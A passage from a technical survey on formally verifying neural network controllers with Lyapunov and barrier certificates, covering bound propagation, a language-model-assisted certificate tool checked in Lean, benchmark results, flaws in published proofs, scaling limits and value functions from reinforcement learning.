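Linear bound propagation gives up exactness in return for speed. It encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the lines are

$$\alpha v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l),$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If the input cannot change sign, no approximation is necessary, because the ReLU is then either zero or equal to its input.

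An example small enough to do by hand is to prove that

$$F(x) = 0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

is positive for every $x$ in the box $[-2, 2]$. One can think of $F$ as the amount by which $V$ falls in one step.

The crudest method computes a range for each part separately. ReLU$(x+1)$ lies between 0 and 3 and ReLU$(x)$ between 0 and 2, so $F \ge 0.2 + 0 - 3 = -2.8$. This bound is far too pessimistic because it combines ReLU$(x+1) = 0$, which needs $x \le -1$, with ReLU$(x) = 2$, which needs $x = 2$.

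Straight lines keep $x$ in the calculation. ReLU$(x+1)$ enters with a plus sign and needs a lower line, say $0.75(x+1)$. ReLU$(x)$ enters with a minus sign and needs its upper line, $(x+2)/2$. Together they give

$$F(x) \ge 0.2 + 0.75(x+1) - 0.75(x+2) = -0.55.$$

The bound is much better but still negative, and no other $\alpha$ improves it. So split the box at zero.

- On $[-2, 0]$, ReLU$(x)$ is zero and ReLU$(x+1)$ is at least zero, so $F \ge 0.2$.
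- On $[0, 2]$, both inputs are positive, so $F = 0.2 + (x+1) - 1.5x = 1.2 - 0.5x \ge 0.2$.

Both halves pass, so $F$ is positive on the whole box. The new bound of 0.2 is in fact the true minimum.

A verifier does the same for large networks. It starts from the output and works back layer by layer, substituting a lower line where a coefficient is positive and an upper line where it is negative, until only the state variables remain. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Sines, products and divisions can also be enclosed by lines or planes, so the plant's equations can go into the same calculation as the policy and $V$. In continuous time, the calculation also includes the gradient of $V$, written out with the chain rule.

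The repeated splitting is called branch-and-bound. The verifier discards each box that passes and cuts the others in two, either along the longest side or along the side that loosens the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but halving every side of a twelve-dimensional box just once produces 4,096 boxes, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

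### The box condition

This type of verifier works on boxes, but the theorems concern sublevel sets, which are curved. Earlier researchers therefore proved that $V$ falls everywhere in a box $B$, then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside $B$.

Yang and colleagues replaced this with a single condition. Write the closed loop as $x_{t+1} = g(x_t)$ and choose a level $\rho$. For every $x$ in $B$, at least one of the following must hold:

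$$V(x) \ge \rho \qquad\text{or}\qquad \bigl[\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \in B\,\bigr].$$

The certified set $S$ consists of all states in $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$. A state in $S$ fails the first alternative, so it must satisfy the second. The next state has a lower $V$ and is still in the box, so it is also in $S$. $S$ is therefore forward-invariant, and the discrete-time argument from the previous section shows that every trajectory in it converges. A bisection procedure searches for the largest workable $\rho$, running the verifier once for each value tried.

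This certifies more than the two-step method because the condition does not require $V$ to fall at states outside $S$, where that may be impossible, as it was for $\dot x = x^3 - x$ in a box that extended past $|x| = 1$. Yang and colleagues saw the effect on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A search during training could always find violations of the older requirement, but training with the new one produced a policy that passed formal verification.

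The other reason is that $S$ can extend up to the walls. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, with $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The largest sublevel set of $V$ inside the square is a disc that covers 79 per cent of it. Under the new condition, any $\rho$ above 2 works, so the certified set is the entire square.

The requirement $g(x) \in B$ also fixes a flaw in the two-step method. In discrete time, a state can jump out of the box in a single step, so the method did not guarantee that its sublevel set was invariant.

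### Training the policy and the certificate together

A network trained only on random samples rarely passes these checks, so researchers build the check into the training. In counterexample-guided training, the algorithm holds the weights fixed while it searches for states that violate the condition, and adds those states to the training data. It then adjusts the weights of both networks to remove the violations collected so far, and searches again.

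Yang and colleagues measure the violation at a state $x$ by

$$L(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\min\bigl\{\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(V(g(x)) - (1-\kappa)V(x)\bigr) + c_0 H(x),\ \rho - V(x)\bigr\}\Bigr),$$

where $H(x)$ is how far the next state lies outside the box and $c_0$ is a positive weight. The minimum expresses the "or" in the box condition, so $L$ is zero exactly where the condition holds. On its own, this loss would reward shrinking $S$ to almost nothing. A further term therefore picks states that the designers want to include and penalizes any whose $V$ is above $\rho$. Another term keeps the weights small, which makes the networks less steep and easier to bound.

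Older projects used an SMT or mixed-integer solver to find the counterexamples, which was slow. Yang and colleagues instead follow the gradient of $L$ uphill from many starting states. This search can miss violations, but that only affects the quality of the training data. The formal verifier runs once at the end, and the certificate is accepted only if it passes.

The approach needs a good initial policy, because otherwise counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage, in which they draw training states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. They also simulate trajectories from inside the estimate and enlarge the training box to contain every state that the converging trajectories pass through.

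Certified training uses the verifier's bounds directly. The lower bound on each box is a formula in the network's weights, so ordinary gradient methods can raise it. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the training data consist of boxes rather than single states. The loss averages ReLU$(-\text{bound})$ over the boxes. The training procedure splits any box whose bound does not rise above zero.

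In the hand example, if the weight on the second ReLU is $w$ instead of 1.5, the best single-pass bound on the full box is $0.2 - w/2$, while the true minimum is 0.2 for any $w$ from 0 to 1.5. Lowering $w$ from 1.5 to 0.3 raises the bound from −0.55 to 0.05, so the proof no longer needs a split. A counterexample search gives no reason to change $w$, since no counterexample exists in either case. In the tutorial's quadrotor comparison, certified training produced a model that took a fifth of the time to verify.

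### Certificates proposed by a language model

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to write certificates as formulas instead of training them. When the problem doesn't specify a policy, the model writes the policy too.

The program first turns the proposed certificate into a list of inequalities to prove. It tests them on a few thousand sampled states, which quickly eliminates bad proposals but proves nothing. It then sends each inequality either to SMT solvers, which get 30 seconds, or straight to a proof assistant called Lean, which also receives any inequality the solvers leave open. A Lean proof is code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. The language model that proposed the certificate also writes these proofs, using Lean's error messages to repair failed attempts. It cannot alter the statement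 to be proved, and an automatic audit rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms. An inequality counts as proved only if a solver or the kernel verifies it, so nobody has to trust the language model. If a proposal fails, the model receives the counterexample or the error report and tries again, up to five proposals in all.

One of the problems is to keep a system with two state variables away from an unsafe disc:

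$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1 + \cos x_1)x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1.$$

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin. The unsafe disc has radius 1 and centre $(2,2)$, and each input must stay between −1 and 1. The model produced $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ as a candidate barrier function, with the policy $u_0 = -x_1/(1+x_1^2)$ and $u_1 = -x_2/(1+x_2^2)$. SMT solvers confirmed that the inputs stay within their limits and that $h$ is non-negative at the start and negative in the unsafe disc. The remaining step was to show that $h$ rises everywhere on the circle $h = 0$.

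None of the solvers managed this. Two of them do not support cosine, dReal needs bounded variables and the problem had none, and the fourth ran out of time. The model's third attempt in Lean succeeded. Write $a$ for $x_1^2$ and $b$ for $x_2^2$, so that $a + b = 1$ on the circle. There,

$$\dot h = \frac{2a}{1+a} + \frac{2b}{1+b} - \frac{7-a}{5}\,x_1x_2 + 0.4\,b\,(1+\cos x_1).$$

Neither $a$ nor $b$ exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least $a + b = 1$. The product $x_1x_2$ lies between −½ and ½, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. Therefore $\dot h \ge 0.3$, so the system cannot cross the circle outwards.

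Cao and colleagues also assembled DynaCertBench, a benchmark of 105 problems. They collected 233 examples from the literature and kept 80 after removing duplicates and disguised easy cases. They then added 11 harder versions of existing problems and 14 new systems with five to ten variables. The problems cover stability, regions of attraction, forward-invariant sets and safety.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems | Verified |
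|---|---|---|
| From the literature | 80 | 66 |
| Harder versions | 11 | 7 |
| New systems | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 105 | 81 |

To find out what Lean added, Cao and colleagues ran the SMT solvers alone on the 81 successful certificates, with 15 minutes for each inequality. The solvers verified 59. The 22 they left unresolved all belong to systems with non-polynomial terms, such as cosines. More time would probably not have helped much, because the solvers had already verified 58 within 30 seconds per inequality. Lean alone verified 64 but took far longer.

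This test uses only certificates that the combined system had already verified, which favours that system. When each version searched for its own certificates, SMT alone solved 57 of the 105 problems, Lean alone solved 60, and the two together solved 81.

The policies and certificates in these proofs are short formulas, not neural networks. The model was instructed to try a constant or linear policy before a nonlinear one. The 81 successes show that language models can find certificates for difficult equations, but not that the method can check a trained network. A Lean proof like the one above depends on inequalities that a person could follow, and a network's thousands of weights have no such structure. Cao and colleagues mention other recent work in Lean that defines neural networks formally and checks bounds for learned controllers, which would be one way to combine Lean proofs with neural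 networks. Existing tools, some of which use neural certificates, solved two problems that LLM2Cert did not.

### Errors in published proofs

A correct proof can establish less than the paper's abstract states. Cao and colleagues tested five earlier tools on the benchmark problems that each could handle. They then rechecked every certificate the tools had accepted, this time against the exact conditions, with no tolerance and no states left out.

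| Type of certificate and check | Problems | Accepted by the tool | Passed the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, SMT | 8 | 0 | – |
| Neural, SMT | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural, linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formula found by reinforcement learning, SMT | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Polynomial network, sum of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Some problems appear in more than one row. Counting each problem once, the tools accepted certificates for 19 problems, and the certificates for 11 of those passed the recheck. Four of the eight failures were delta-sat answers, which do not settle whether the certificate is valid, so a failed recheck does not necessarily mean the certificate is false.

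Many checks exclude a small ball around the equilibrium, because the inequality is nearly an equality there and tolerance or rounding error can exceed the margin. Others, such as Li and colleagues' check, exclude a small sublevel set. These checks show that every trajectory enters the excluded set and, under a suitable condition, stays there, which is a weaker result than convergence to the equilibrium.

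A tolerance has a similar effect. One code example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues accepts $V(g(x)) - 0.9V(x) < 10^{-6}$ instead of requiring the left side to be zero or less. When $V(x)$ is below $10^{-5}$, the tolerance is larger than the required decrease of $0.1V(x)$, so the check no longer shows that $V$ falls.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use a calculation to cover the states near the origin, where the system is almost linear, $\dot x \approx Ax$. They add a quadratic term to the neural $V$ and choose it so that $\dot V = -\alpha\|x\|^2$ plus a remainder that shrinks faster than $\|x\|^2$. They then use the network's weights and the curvature of the plant's equations to compute a radius within which the remainder is too small to stop $V$ from decreasing. This proves the condition inside the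 radius, so dReal checks only the states outside it. The method needs a stable linear part, so it would not work for $\dot x = -x^3$. They tested it on two systems, each with two variables and no neural policy.

A checker can safely enclose a function between two lines, because the true value always lies between them, but replacing the function with a similar one can invalidate the proof. For example, the polynomial $x - x^3/6$ is a common approximation of $\sin x$, and at $x = 1$ it is off by 0.008. If $V$ falls by less than the error this causes, the proof holds for the approximate system but may not hold for the real one. Rewriting the plant as line segments for a mixed-integer solver causes the same problem, unless the proof accounts for the difference.

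Computers usually round numbers to about 7 or 16 significant digits. A sum-of-squares solver therefore returns an identity that holds only approximately, and rounding error can mask a small negative remainder. Rounding can also invalidate linear bounds computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, unless the program rounds every step in the safe direction. Lean avoids the problem in LLM2Cert because the formulas contain exact fractions.

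**A target that is not an equilibrium.** A Lyapunov check can easily miss a mistake like the one Li and colleagues found in the released policy that pushes a block off its target. A smooth $V$ has its minimum at the target, so its gradient is zero there and $\dot V = 0$ however hard the policy pushes. The violation appears only at nearby states, for example when the block is already drifting slowly in the direction of the push. Those are the states that many checks leave out. A simple remedy is to build the equilibrium into the policy. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the target and add the correct input $u^*$:

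$$\pi(x) = \mathrm{clamp}\bigl(\phi(x) - \phi(x^*) + u^*\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ is the network and clamp cuts the result off at the motor's limits. Whatever the weights, $\pi(x^*) = u^*$.

A mistake in the checking code can leave states unchecked. In 2023, Wu and colleagues published a method that used mixed-integer programming and tested it on examples including a simulated aircraft with six state variables. They meant to check every state in a box except those where all six variables were below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code had confused the largest variable with the smallest, so it skipped every state in which any variable was below 0.1, about 47 per cent of the box. After the correction, training on this example no longer succeeded. Lean would not catch the same mistake in the statement of a theorem, because its kernel checks only that the proof establishes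 the statement as written.

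## How large a system and how large a region have been certified

Formal proofs for neural policies become scarce at about six state variables, the number in the simulated aircraft on which Wu and colleagues' method failed after the correction. For larger systems, some reported regions are very large, but the evidence for them is usually a search that found no violation or a sample of trajectories that all converged.

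### Larger regions, weaker checks

Before 2024, most verified neural policies took the full state as input. Yang and colleagues verified policies that control a pendulum and a planar quadrotor from sensor readings alone, with a second network estimating the state. The certificate then has to cover more variables, because the closed loop's state also includes the estimation error of each variable. For a pendulum whose policy measures only the angle, it has to cover four: the angle, the speed, and the estimation error of each.

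Their method still works inside a box that the designer chooses in advance. A year later, Li and colleagues let the box grow during training and reported far larger regions. They trained each system five times from different random starts, and all five runs passed the check shown in the last column. Each baseline figure comes from whichever of three earlier methods gave the largest region.

| System | State variables | Best baseline volume | New volume | Ratio | Ratio per axis | Strongest check passed |
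|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | Formal proof |
| Sliding block | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | 2.0 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | 2.3 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | Formal proof |
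| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 | Formal proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 380 | 2.7 | Adversarial search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 150,000 | 7.3 | Adversarial search |
| Ducted-fan aircraft | 6 | none | 43,100 | – | – | Adversarial search |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | – | Sampled trajectories |

The volumes are products of metres, radians and speeds, so they can only be compared within a row. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 5 to 150,000 times, although three of the two-variable systems fall below that range. On the cart and pole, the best baseline succeeded in one run out of five, so the factor of 330 comes from a single trained policy.

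Most of the factor of 150,000 comes from states outside the box that earlier projects used for the planar quadrotor. That box has a volume of about 2,700 in the same units, so a perfect method confined to it could have improved on the baseline by a factor of at most 61. The remaining factor of about 2,400 required states that the earlier methods never considered. Some of these are extreme, since the final training box allows tilts of up to 12 radians (nearly two full turns) and spins of 14 turns per second, and the equations don't include air resistance.

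The regions behind this factor were also checked in different ways. The earlier methods were designed to end in a formal proof, and Yang and colleagues' planar quadrotor policy was formally verified. The region of 6.6 million was checked only with a gradient-based search, which found no violations. For this system, Li and colleagues proved only that a smaller set, $V \le 0.2$, is forward-invariant. They checked that $V$ decreases in a very thin shell just outside the set, which does not show that the quadrotor settles.

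### What a volume ratio means

If a region grows by the same factor along every axis, its volume grows by that factor raised to the number of state variables. A region with 150,000 times the volume in six dimensions is therefore only about 7.3 times as wide along each axis, because $7.3^6 \approx 150{,}000$. This is still a big improvement, but it is of the same order as the 4.3-fold increase in width for the cart and pole, where the volume grew 330-fold.

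In high dimensions, comparing regions by volume makes a small shortfall in radius look large. In twelve dimensions, a certificate with the right shape but a radius 10 per cent too small covers only $0.9^{12} \approx 28$ per cent of the true region's volume. A certificate of the same shape that covers half the volume is less than 6 per cent too small along each axis.

Volume also doesn't show a region's shape. An engineer who wants a drone to recover from a gust needs to know how far the region extends in the direction of the push, and a region with a much larger volume can still be narrower in that direction.

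Higher dimension also weakens the evidence from samples. Li and colleagues sampled a million trajectories for the full quadrotor, and all of them converged. If the trajectories started evenly across the region, failures could still occupy up to about three millionths of its volume, at 95 per cent confidence. A scaled-down copy of the region with that volume would be 0.2 per cent as wide as the original in two dimensions and 35 per cent as wide in twelve. Sampling can therefore miss a set of failing states a third as wide as the whole region on every axis, though the chance of starting in it is tiny. For some purposes only that chance matters, and statistical certificates, which bound it properly, have reached 500 dimensions.

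### How long the proofs take

Checking time is no longer an obstacle for systems with two variables. The SMT solver dReal needed 39,265 seconds, nearly 11 hours, to check the certificate for the Van der Pol oscillator, while Li and colleagues' extension of the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN needed 3.94 seconds. On the other two-variable systems, the extension took between 3 and 4 seconds, compared with 2 to 28 minutes for dReal.

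Part of the gain comes from Li and colleagues' verifier adjusting the level of $V$ during a single run instead of bisecting over levels. When it finds a violation near the edge of the region, it lowers the level just enough to exclude that state. The boxes it has already proved remain valid because the new region is a subset of the old one. It handles violations near the equilibrium similarly, by enlarging the small set that the proof leaves out. On the cart and pole, this excluded set ended up occupying 0.003 per cent of the region's volume.

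The cart and pole, which has two more variables, took much longer, at 76,443 seconds (about 21 hours), and dReal returned no answer for it. For the planar quadrotor, proving that one set is invariant took 209,504 seconds (about 58 hours).

### Why the time grows so fast

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound $\nabla V \cdot f$, a sum with one product for each state variable. Linear bounds on products are loose. Suppose the only known constraint on a product's two factors is that each lies between −1 and 1. When both factors are zero, their product is zero, but any plane that stays below the product over the whole range is at −1 or lower at that point. In general, this error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two factors' ranges.

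If each factor varies by no more than the width $w$ of the box being checked, the errors from $n$ state variables can add up to $nw^2/4$. If $V$ falls with a margin of 0.01, the verifier needs $nw^2/4 \le 0.01$, so it has to cut each axis of a unit cube into $\sqrt{25n}$ pieces, which makes $(25n)^{n/2}$ boxes.

| State variables | Boxes | Time at a million boxes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | an instant |
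| 4 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 3.4 million | 3.4 seconds |
| 8 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 12 | 730 trillion | 23 years |

The times are only illustrative. A real verifier uses large boxes where $V$ falls steeply and very small ones near the equilibrium, where the margin approaches zero. Real systems also have steeper functions and larger regions than this example. But the number of variables appears in both the base and the exponent, so faster hardware helps little.

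The discrete-time condition compares $V$ at two successive states and contains no gradient, so it avoids these products. The three baseline methods in the table all work in discrete time. Li and colleagues kept continuous time and improved the bounds instead. For example, the verifier could already bound the derivative of tanh, $1 - \tanh^2$, by combining its rules for tanh and for squares, but the bounds were loose. Li and colleagues derived lines that enclose the bell-shaped derivative directly.

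### Eight variables with smoother networks

Another way to reduce the number of boxes is to use a network for which a limit on curvature is known in advance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, July 2026) builds both the policy and $V$ from layers that cannot stretch distances, followed by a fixed scaling. This gives known limits on each network's slope and on its second and third derivatives.

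This helps because a smooth function stays close to its tangent. For a two-layer tanh network with slope at most 1, the slope alone guarantees only that the output changes by at most 0.1 within a box that extends 0.1 from its centre. For a common type of layer, the curvature is at most 0.77, so the output also differs from the tangent at the centre by at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.77 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.004$.

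The restriction has little effect on $V$, since a Lyapunov function multiplied by a positive constant is still a Lyapunov function. A policy can't be scaled down this way because the motor has to push hard enough, so the cart's policy has a slope limit of 84.

Wei and colleagues verified six systems on one graphics card. These are the average times for five of them, with a two-layer $V$:

| System | State variables | Time to prove $V$ positive | Time to prove $V$ falls |
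|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.4 s | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.8 s | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9 s | 9.5 hours |

The robot arm result extends formal checking to a system with eight variables, and the quadrotor result covers convergence as well as invariance. Both certificates show that the state approaches a small ball around the target and stays near it under a slight disturbance, such as a vertical force of 0.025 newtons on the arm.

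But the regions are small. The quadrotor has to start within 40 centimetres of its target horizontally and tilted by less than 17 degrees. The cart's certified region has a volume of about 0.5, compared with 306 for the one that Li and colleagues certified in 21 hours. The two carts differ in mass and motor, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the size of the regions must explain a large part of the difference in certification time.

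The algorithm reports success if its lower bound on the margin of decrease is at least zero, or if its upper and lower bounds are within a millionth of each other. In the second case, the condition may fail by up to a millionth, while the decrease required for the arm next to the excluded ball is only about a quarter of a millionth. Only a run that ends with a non-negative lower bound proves that $V$ falls everywhere it should.

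Going from four variables to six multiplied the time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. If each further pair of variables multiplied it by 38 to 68, twelve variables would take between one and a half and five years on the same card. This is a crude extrapolation from three different machines. Wei and colleagues expect formal verification to become intractable eventually as dimensions are added.

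### The 2026 verification competition

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers from this annual competition. One benchmark has 80 problems about Lyapunov functions for a planar quadrotor. In each, the verifier must determine whether the stability condition holds at every state in a ring, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ chosen at random.

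Two tools, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Vibecheck's makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code. No other tool proved any rings, though two found some of the counterexamples.

The competition's rules limit a benchmark to six hours in total, so the average time limit was at most four and a half minutes per question. That is far less than the 58 hours for one invariant set, but the questions are easier because each ring is only part of a region and the policies come from certified training. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so its proofs may not hold for the equations themselves.

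Another benchmark covers safety certificates, which must show that a system stays within its constraints and that a set is invariant. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. Three tools solved all 12 of its questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

These control networks are tiny. For the eight-variable robot arm, Wei and colleagues' $V$ has 128 hidden neurons and the policy has 32. In the same competition, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those properties concern small changes to a single image, whereas a Lyapunov condition has to hold across a region of the state space. The difficulty of checking a certificate therefore depends much more on the number of state variables and the extent of the region than on the size of the network.

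### Certificates that are positive by design

Part of the checking can be avoided. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, November 2026) compares several types of network that satisfy $V(0) = 0$ and $V(x) > 0$ elsewhere whatever their weights, so a mixed-integer solver only has to prove that $V$ decreases. Yang and colleagues had already made their $V$ positive by adding a term that grows with distance from the target.

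The saving is limited, because positivity is the cheap part. On Wei and colleagues' robot arm it took 9 seconds out of more than 9 hours. The structure affects the shape of the region more than the running time. One of the networks satisfies

$$\tfrac{\mu^2}{2}\|x\|^2 \;\le\; V(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{\nu^2}{2}\|x\|^2$$

for constants $\mu$ and $\nu$ fixed in advance. Every sublevel set then contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{2c}/\nu$ and fits inside one of radius $\sqrt{2c}/\mu$. If $\nu = 2\mu$, the certified region cannot extend more than twice as far in one direction as in another, even if the true region is long and thin. Another type is convex, so its sublevel sets are convex too, while a region of attraction need not be.

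Ledesma Martin and Pauli also enlarge the region after training. Once the solver has verified a box, they widen the box by a fixed step and check only the new ring around it, without retraining. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, both with two state variables.

### Neural against polynomial certificates

A neural $V$ is harder to check than a polynomial, so it should certify a larger region to justify the extra work. Wei and colleagues compared their certified regions with those of a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard linear controller, which has a quadratic Lyapunov function. The figures are percentages of the box under study, and the ranges cover networks with two to four layers.

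| System | Quadratic | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 23 | 72–75 |
| Path following | 51 | 62–64 |
| Third-order test system | 0.12 | 40–42 |
| Cart and pole | 0.19 | 5.4 |

The neural regions are larger in every case. The controllers differ as well as the certificates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of $V$. It is also unfair to polynomials, because a quadratic is only the simplest polynomial certificate. (Extra layers added little to the neural regions, but on the cart and pole they raised the checking time from 13 to 78 seconds.)

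For the twelve unconnected plants from the section on stability theorems, each with $\dot x = x^3 - x$, Lyapunov functions of higher degree certify much more of the cube-shaped region of attraction. The sum of squares of the states certifies only about one part in 3,000 of its volume. A sum of fourth powers certifies 5 per cent and a sum of eighth powers 37 per cent, because their sublevel sets extend further into the corners of the cube. Sum-of-squares programming can in principle prove all three results.

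The drawback is the size of the optimization problem. To show that a polynomial of degree $2d$ in $n$ variables is a sum of squares, a general solver uses a matrix with one row for each product of variables of degree up to $d$, or $\binom{n+d}{d}$ rows in total. The three proofs need polynomials of degree 4, 8 and 16, so in twelve variables their matrices have 91, 1,820 and 125,970 rows. Solvers can easily handle the smallest, but they cannot handle the largest unless they exploit the problem's symmetry.

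At a fixed low degree, polynomial methods scale to twelve variables much better than cutting space into boxes, but the certified region fits poorly and the plant must be polynomial. A neural $V$ can take almost any shape, but the box methods described here cannot check it in twelve dimensions. Some polynomial work relies on weak evidence too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier sum-of-squares project on cart-poles and quadrotors among those that used sampled trajectories to validate their controllers.

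### Certifying a system in parts

An obvious reply to all this is that nobody has to treat a large system as one block. Take any number of the same plants and arrange them in a ring, so that each feels a push from the next:

$$\dot x_i = x_i^3 - x_i + 0.19\,x_{i+1}.$$

Suppose every $|x_j|$ is at most $r$. A plant at $x_i = r$ then has a velocity of at most $r^3 - r + 0.19r$, which is negative whenever $0 < r < 0.9$. The same holds at $-r$ with the signs reversed, so no plant can leave the box. Since the argument also works for every smaller $r$, all the plants converge to zero. The proof needs one inequality in one variable per plant, so a system of a thousand plants needs a thousand easy checks. No larger cube of this kind would work, because a ring with every plant at exactly 0.9 stays there.

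The method succeeds because the plants influence each other weakly. Now connect two of them more strongly:

$$\dot x = x^3 - x + 2y, \qquad \dot y = y^3 - y - 2x.$$

When the plants are checked separately, the check on each must allow for the worst push from the other, which is twice the other's displacement. That push outweighs the plant's own restoring force, so no box around the origin passes, whatever its proportions. Yet the system is stable, because with $V = x^2 + y^2$ the two coupling terms cancel and $V$ falls throughout the disc $x^2 + y^2 < 1$. The separate checks fail because they bound the size of each push but ignore that the effects of the two pushes on $V$ always cancel.

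Compositional proofs therefore suit systems such as networks of loosely linked machines, and Wei and colleagues name decentralized structure as one direction for future work. These proofs are less useful for a single body such as a quadrotor. It can accelerate sideways only by tilting, so a policy that holds it in place must choose its tilt based on its position, and the tilt then changes the position. A proof that assumes the worst possible tilt when checking the position, and the worst possible position when checking the tilt, ignores the feedback that keeps the quadrotor hovering.

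## Certifying policies that were trained only for reward

Engineers trained most of the policies described so far together with their certificates, so they could change a policy whenever a proof failed. Reinforcement learning usually involves no certificate. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. Anyone who later wants a guarantee can look for a certificate that fits the existing policy, or retrain the policy until a proof succeeds. Retraining makes the proof easier, but the guarantee then applies to a different policy. Certifying the policy unchanged is closer to the case of a capable agent that already exists, and researchers have made less progress on it.

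### The value function as a certificate

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward the agent will collect from each state. Control engineers prefer costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If $c(x)$ is the cost of one step at state $x$, $x'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value is

$$V(x) = c(x) + \gamma c(x') + \gamma^2 c(x'') + \dots = c(x) + \gamma V(x').$$

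Suppose the cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the policy stays at the target once there. Then $V$ is also zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), $V(x') = V(x) - c(x)$, so $V$ falls at each step by the cost of that step. $V$ is a sum of future costs, the discrete-time counterpart of the integral in the converse theorems. Training produces an estimate of this sum as a by-product, so we don't need to know every trajectory in advance.

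Discounting spoils the argument. Solving the equation for $V(x')$ and subtracting $V(x)$ gives

$$V(x') - V(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)V(x) - c(x)}{\gamma},$$

so $V$ falls only where $c(x) > (1-\gamma)V(x)$. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the present cost and all future ones. $V$ therefore falls only while the present cost is above that average.

This problem does not arise for a policy that halves the displacement at each step, $x' = x/2$, with $c = x^2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. At $x = 1$ the value is 1.29, and the cost of 1 is far above the threshold of 0.129. One step later the value has fallen to 0.32.

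Suppose a robot is 1 metre from its charging station, with a wall in between. It first has to move to a point 2 metres from the station, and from there it reaches the station in one step. If the cost is the squared distance to the station, the costs at the three positions are 1, 4 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value $V$ is 4 at the second position and $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$ at the start. $V$ rises from 3 to 4 on the first step, even though the policy gets the robot to the station. $V$ would fall at every step if $\gamma$ were above 0.75.

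A rising $V$ can also mean that the policy really is unstable. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, discuss the system $x' = 2x + u$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the policy with the lowest discounted cost is $u = -0.618x$, which gives $x' = 1.382x$. The state grows without bound, yet the value is only $2.24x^2$, because the discount shrinks future costs faster than they grow. For this system, the best policy is stable only if $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3.

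An older test by Postoyan and colleagues establishes stability here only for $\gamma$ above 0.809. But the value function $V$ is a valid certificate for every $\gamma$ above 1/3, because it has the form $Px^2$ and so falls whenever the state shrinks. The test is conservative because it relies on general bounds rather than the policy's actual behaviour. In a similar calculation, the cost is at least $x^2$ and the value is at most $4.24x^2$, its level without discounting, so $V$ must fall if $1 > 4.24(1-\gamma)$, which means $\gamma > 0.764$.

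The value function a network learns is also inexact. If its estimate is off by up to $e$ at each state, a true fall in value of less than $2e$ can look like a rise. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list as an open problem whether certificates remain valid under such approximation errors.

### Falling on average

Long and colleagues leave the policy alone and repair the value function in two ways. They add a residual term, a new network $\varphi$ that they train to correct the learned value function $J$:

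$$V(x) = |J(x) - J(0)| + |\varphi(x) - \varphi(0)| + 0.01\|x\|^2.$$

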